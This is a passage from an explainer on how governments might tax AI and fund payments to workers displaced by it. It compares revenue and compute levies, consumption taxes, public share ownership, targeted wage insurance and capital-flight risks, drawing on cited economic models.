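- Dario Amodei has floated a levy of 3% on revenue from the use of models, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo a 10% surcharge reserved for displaced workers, The AI Daily Brief reports. On OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of $131 billion, these would raise $11 and $38 per resident.
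- A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centers would raise $1.76 billion a year, or $5 per resident, by its sponsor's estimate in Thomson Reuters.

A 10% tax on AI spending would raise 1% of GDP only if Americans spent 10% of GDP on AI. Peterson's calculation uses a figure of $5 trillion a year in worldwide AI spending by 2036. Even if spending reached that level and the United States could tax all of it at 10%, the tax would raise about 1% of American GDP that year.

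A fixed charge per token also becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. On a model that costs $5 per million tokens, a charge of 50 cents per million is a 10% tax. If the price of that quality of AI then dropped 70% a year, a million tokens would cost 14 cents after three years, and the tax would be almost four times the price. Representative Greg Casar's bill, introduced in August 2026, would avoid both this problem and any attempt to redefine a token. Casar explains in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax* that labs would pay on their tokens or their revenue, whichever gave the higher tax.

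Companies owe taxes on revenue whether or not they make money, as the Cato Institute (2026) points out in criticizing another Senate proposal. In its example, a 3% levy would cost a data center with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. If the margin were 5%, the levy would take three-fifths of the profit. Data centers could pass some of the tax on to customers, who would then pay more for AI or use less of it.

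Bores would add warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose the government held warrants to buy 5% of Anthropic, or about 900 million shares, at $250 each. If the shares doubled from their $83 offer price to $166, the warrants would be worthless, while an ordinary 5% stake would be worth $437 per resident. If the shares rose tenfold to $830, the warrants would be worth $522 billion, or about $1,530 per resident, against $2,180 for the ordinary stake. Warrants would therefore pay nothing after moderate success but most of what ordinary shares would pay after extreme success, when workers are most likely to need the money. They also cost existing shareholders less today, which might make a larger stake easier to negotiate.

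The last part of Bores's plan would cut tax deductions for AI investment that leads to less work. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax at 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment, drawing on work by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They argue that this gap has led companies to automate work even where machines are barely better than people. Companies deduct wages as they pay them, so letting them deduct the full cost of machines immediately doesn't by itself favor machines. Most of the gap comes from the taxes that workers and employers pay on wages.

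### Which taxes survive if wages shrink?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which taxes would still work as AI took over more of production. Their formula for the most that a tax on labor can raise is:

maximum revenue ÷ GDP = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their work when the tax on it rises. The table uses an illustrative ε of 0.5.

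| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 22.9% | 90% | 21% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American governments now collect about 25% of GDP in taxes of all kinds. With a labor share below about 29%, labor taxes alone couldn't raise that share of GDP at any tax rate. In the techno-optimist case, where the labor share falls to 22.9%, GDP would be so much larger that governments could still collect more dollars than today, but they would have to tax workers at extreme rates.

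Korinek and Lockwood conclude that consumption should become the main tax base while people still spend most of what the economy produces. A steady consumption tax takes the same fraction of a dollar whether its owner earned it, inherited it or received it as a dividend. If a 25% tax raises the price of a $100 basket of goods to $125, $100 of income buys $80 worth of goods. The tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. Unlike a yearly tax on investment income, a steady consumption tax doesn't penalize people for saving and spending later.

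Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, or $20.6 trillion in 2025, so each percentage point of tax on all of it would raise about $206 billion. Paying every resident $1,000 a year would require a 1.7% tax, and the basic income that costs 11% of GDP would require a 16.5% tax. Actual consumption taxes exempt many purchases, and if Congress exempted half of all spending, these rates would have to double.

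The people who receive the payments also pay the tax. If a 5% tax on spending were returned equally, each resident would get about $3,000 a year. Someone who spends $20,000 a year would pay $1,000 and gain $2,000, while someone who spends $150,000 would lose $4,500. The dividend would help people whose spending had fallen after a job loss, but on average residents would get back only what they paid.

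Tabarrok suggests a related change, replacing payroll taxes with a broad consumption tax. Payroll taxes raise about 6% of GDP, and replacing them would take a tax of nearly 9% on all consumption. The swap wouldn't fund a dividend, because the revenue already pays for Social Security and Medicare. But it would protect that revenue if wages shrank, and it would make people cheaper to employ. Payroll taxes take 15.3% of most wages, or about $12,400 a year on the average job, and the employer pays half.

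Retirees would lose from the swap unless the government compensated them. They paid payroll taxes throughout their careers and would now pay tax again when they spent their savings. Social Security benefits rise with consumer prices, which would cover part of the cost.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when people buy them for their own use, because a tax on a business's tokens, like a tax on its machines, makes the business produce in a more expensive way. Exempting businesses would also exempt most of what Bores wants to tax, since companies buy much of the labs' output. A tax on technology that replaces workers can still be worthwhile if redistribution is costly, because it steers inventors toward technology that helps workers. That exception favors Bores, but Korinek and Lockwood expect the benefit to fade as labor loses its value.

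They also consider a more distant future in which AI systems own the capital and use much of its output for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would miss that output, so the government would have to tax AI capital directly. Higher taxes today, however, would leave less capital to tax later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. It rises to about 11% if people are less willing to postpone consumption and AI capital grows quickly.

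### What would a tax-funded dividend do to the economy?

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, model a tax-funded AI dividend in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*. In their model, AI hardware is a separate kind of capital from buildings and other equipment, and the population consists of low-skill workers, high-skill workers and entrepreneurs, who own the firms. The government taxes income from AI capital, after depreciation, at a separate rate and pays the proceeds equally to everyone.

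The tax raises the most money at a rate of about 92%, compared with 27% on other capital income. Even then it raises little, because AI capital earns only 1.3% of output. Luduvice and Pinheiro modeled the tax at today's AI prices and after the price of AI hardware had halved. They also modeled a much larger payment of $12,000 per person, funded mainly by raising the consumption tax from 6.4% to 28%. The table compares each case with the starting economy. The welfare rows give the permanent percentage change in consumption that people would value as much as the policy.

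| | AI price halves, no new tax | 92% AI tax, current price | 92% AI tax, half price | $12,000 payment, half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.0% | −1.8% | −0.9% | −5.2% |
| AI capital | +89% | −63% | −31% | +1% |
| Transfer, share of average worker's income | Not reported | 3.4% | 3.7% | 20% |
| Welfare, low-skill workers | +0.2% | +0.4% | +1.1% | +3.7% |
| Welfare, high-skill workers | +1.5% | −2.2% | −0.4% | −4.6% |
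| Welfare, entrepreneurs | −0.2% | −0.7% | −0.7% | −8.2% |
| Welfare, average | +0.6% | −0.6% | +0.4% | −0.1% |

The starting economy already has a transfer worth 2.9% of an average worker's income. The 92% tax raises that by half a percentage point, or roughly $300 per person at current prices, and lowers output by 1.8%. The economy loses about $5 of yearly output for each extra dollar of transfers. A government could reduce that loss by choosing a rate well below the revenue-maximizing one, but it would raise less revenue.

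In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, cheaper AI hardware raises average welfare by 0.6% without the AI tax and 0.4% with it. The gain they emphasize under the tax therefore comes from the cheaper hardware. The tax reduces the total gain while moving some of it to low-skill workers, so the case for the policy rests on giving that redistribution more weight than it gets in the model's average.

The $12,000 payment helps low-skill workers most, but it leaves output about 6% lower than it would be with cheaper AI and no payment. AI capital hardly grows, even though its price has halved.

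These results describe an economy in which AI mostly helps skilled workers. The model's estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and the combination of skilled workers and their equipment is 0.89, slightly below 1. If AI replaced those workers, its share of income would be larger, the same tax would raise more, and the case for a dividend would be stronger. The model is therefore a better guide to a dividend paid now than to one paid after mass displacement.

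### Owning shares instead of receiving checks

A dividend funded by taxes lasts only as long as lawmakers keep voting for it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, sort the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income:

- Universal basic income gives people cash, and they influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
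- A sovereign wealth fund owns shares for the public, so the state can also act as a shareholder.
- Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their own, with dividends and possibly votes.
- An extreme version would also let people switch off some of the machines they own, much as workers can withhold their labor in a strike.

The same profits pay for the same income under all of these arrangements, but they differ in who can stop the payments and who bears the risk. A person with $20,000 in shares that pay 5% receives $1,000 a year, the same as someone with a $1,000 basic income. Congress could cancel the basic income in its next budget, but would have to tax or seize property to stop the dividends. However, the shareholder could lose $8,000 in a 40% crash, or sell everything in the first week and receive no dividends afterward. Many plans to give people shares therefore restrict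 sales.

Trammell and Ho describe the worry behind asset ownership, which is that democracy and the welfare state may have grown partly because elites needed workers, and that this protection would disappear if machines did the work. They think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor the market doesn't value. People with a basic income could also buy shares. The state has a reason to give them shares instead if they would save too little, if concentrated ownership threatens everyone, or if a large fund invests more cheaply.

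A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would pay out far more today than one that held only the AI labs. American corporations earn $4.03 trillion a year after tax, so the public would need to own 8.5% of them to pay each resident $1,000 a year if the companies distributed all their profits, or 17% if they distributed half. The fund would also collect if AI's gains went to the companies that use AI instead of the labs.

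Acquiring the shares is the hard part. Baker puts the stock market at 40 times earnings, and at that price, shares that earn $342 billion a year would cost nearly $14 trillion, almost half of GDP. Borrowing that much at 4% would cost about $550 billion a year in interest, more than the shares earn. Baker's share levy would give the government shares across the economy without having to buy them, but much of the income from those shares would have to replace corporate tax revenue that the government already spends.

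Encouraging private saving has drawbacks too. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) modeled a program that induced Americans under 35, except the highest earners, to save about $50,000 each by 2030. In the model, the program helped low-skill workers born between 1980 and 2009, but its taxes and transfers lowered GDP by 0.5% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

### Paying only the people who lose work

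Limiting the payments to displaced workers would do more to close the gap than any of these taxes. With $100 billion a year, the government could give every resident $292, or give 5 million displaced workers $20,000 each, a fifth of the average job's compensation. For workers who found new jobs that paid 15% less, $20,000 would more than cover the average loss of $14,700.

Replacing half of the average job's compensation for 5 million people would cost $245 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, which a 1.2% consumption tax could fund. Giving everyone the same payment, so that no one had to prove a loss, would cost 54% of GDP. The savings from targeting shrink as more people lose work, and at about 70 million displaced workers the targeted program would cost 11% of GDP, as much as the basic income.

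Narrower payments would require the government to decide who lost work because of AI. A firm may lay off accountants because it bought AI, because interest rates rose, or because a rival that uses AI took its customers. A graduate whom nobody hires has no layoff to cite as evidence. Firms could also blame AI for ordinary layoffs if that brought their workers money, or deny using it if they had to pay. The United States tried a similar test with Trade Adjustment Assistance, under which groups of workers petitioned the Labor Department to certify that foreign trade had cost them their jobs. The department's authority to certify new groups lapsed in 2022.

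A larger version of unemployment insurance that pays everyone who loses a job, regardless of the cause, would be simpler. It would cover more people than AI displaces, but workers laid off for other reasons need the money too.

Payments that stop when someone finds work also discourage people from taking it. A person who gives up a $20,000 benefit for a $25,000 job is only $5,000 better off, as if the government taxed the wage at 80%. Wage insurance weakens this effect because it continues after the person is hired. If it covered half the gap between an old salary of $98,000 and a new one of $83,300, the worker would receive $7,350 a year and lose 50 cents of that for every extra dollar earned, up to the old salary.

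A universal payment avoids both problems because nobody loses it by working, although the taxes that fund it can discourage work. Korinek and Lockwood note that work incentives matter less as AI reduces the value of human labor. Requiring work in exchange for the payment then makes sense only if work has benefits that people would otherwise overlook, such as social contact or structure.

Rep. Greg Casar's bill would instead spend AI tax revenue on jobs such as building housing and caring for children and the elderly, and the tax rate would rise with unemployment, according to his office. At $98,000 a job, $100 billion would employ about a million people, a fifth of the 5 million in the example. The program would produce housing and care as well as income, but local agencies would have to find useful work for people with very different skills.

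### What if companies or their capital leave?

Benzell and Ye model 17 regions with automation sped up tenfold. When the United States alone funds a $5,000 basic income from corporate taxes, capital-intensive businesses leave and every group is worse off. When a consumption tax or a progressive income tax funds the same payment, the bottom 76% of earners gain, but GDP is 2% to 3% lower by 2050. Companies can move to avoid a profit tax much more easily than their customers can move to avoid a tax on purchases.

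The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a tax on mobile capital ends up falling on workers, because investors go elsewhere, which leaves workers with less capital to work with and lowers their wages. The easier AI infrastructure is to move, the more such a tax hurts the people it is meant to help.

Public ownership of shares would partly solve the problem of companies moving abroad. Trammell and Ho point out that shareholders collect dividends wherever a company does business or moves its headquarters. This protects shares the public already owns, but not shares it hopes to get later, since founders who expected to hand over half of their next company could incorporate it abroad.

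A tax on rents should slow investment least, but it is hard to tell rent from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten labs. Nine fail and the tenth returns $120 billion, leaving a $20 billion profit on the $100 billion invested. A 50% tax on the winner's $110 billion gain would take $55 billion and turn that profit into a $35 billion loss. If the government also refunded half of the $90 billion lost on the failures, investors would keep a $10 billion profit. Taxing gains without sharing losses can therefore discourage investment in labs worth building, even if the winner's profit looks excessive.

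An American dividend would pay nothing to workers outside the United States, and their governments can't easily tax American labs' profits. Those governments can tax purchases of AI services instead. If firms in another country replaced $1 trillion of pay with AI that cost $250 billion, a 20% sales tax would raise $50 billion, or 5% of the lost pay. Local employers would have saved the other $750 billion, which their government could tax through profits or consumption. Taxing those savings works less well if a single foreign supplier can charge nearly as much as the replaced workers were paid.
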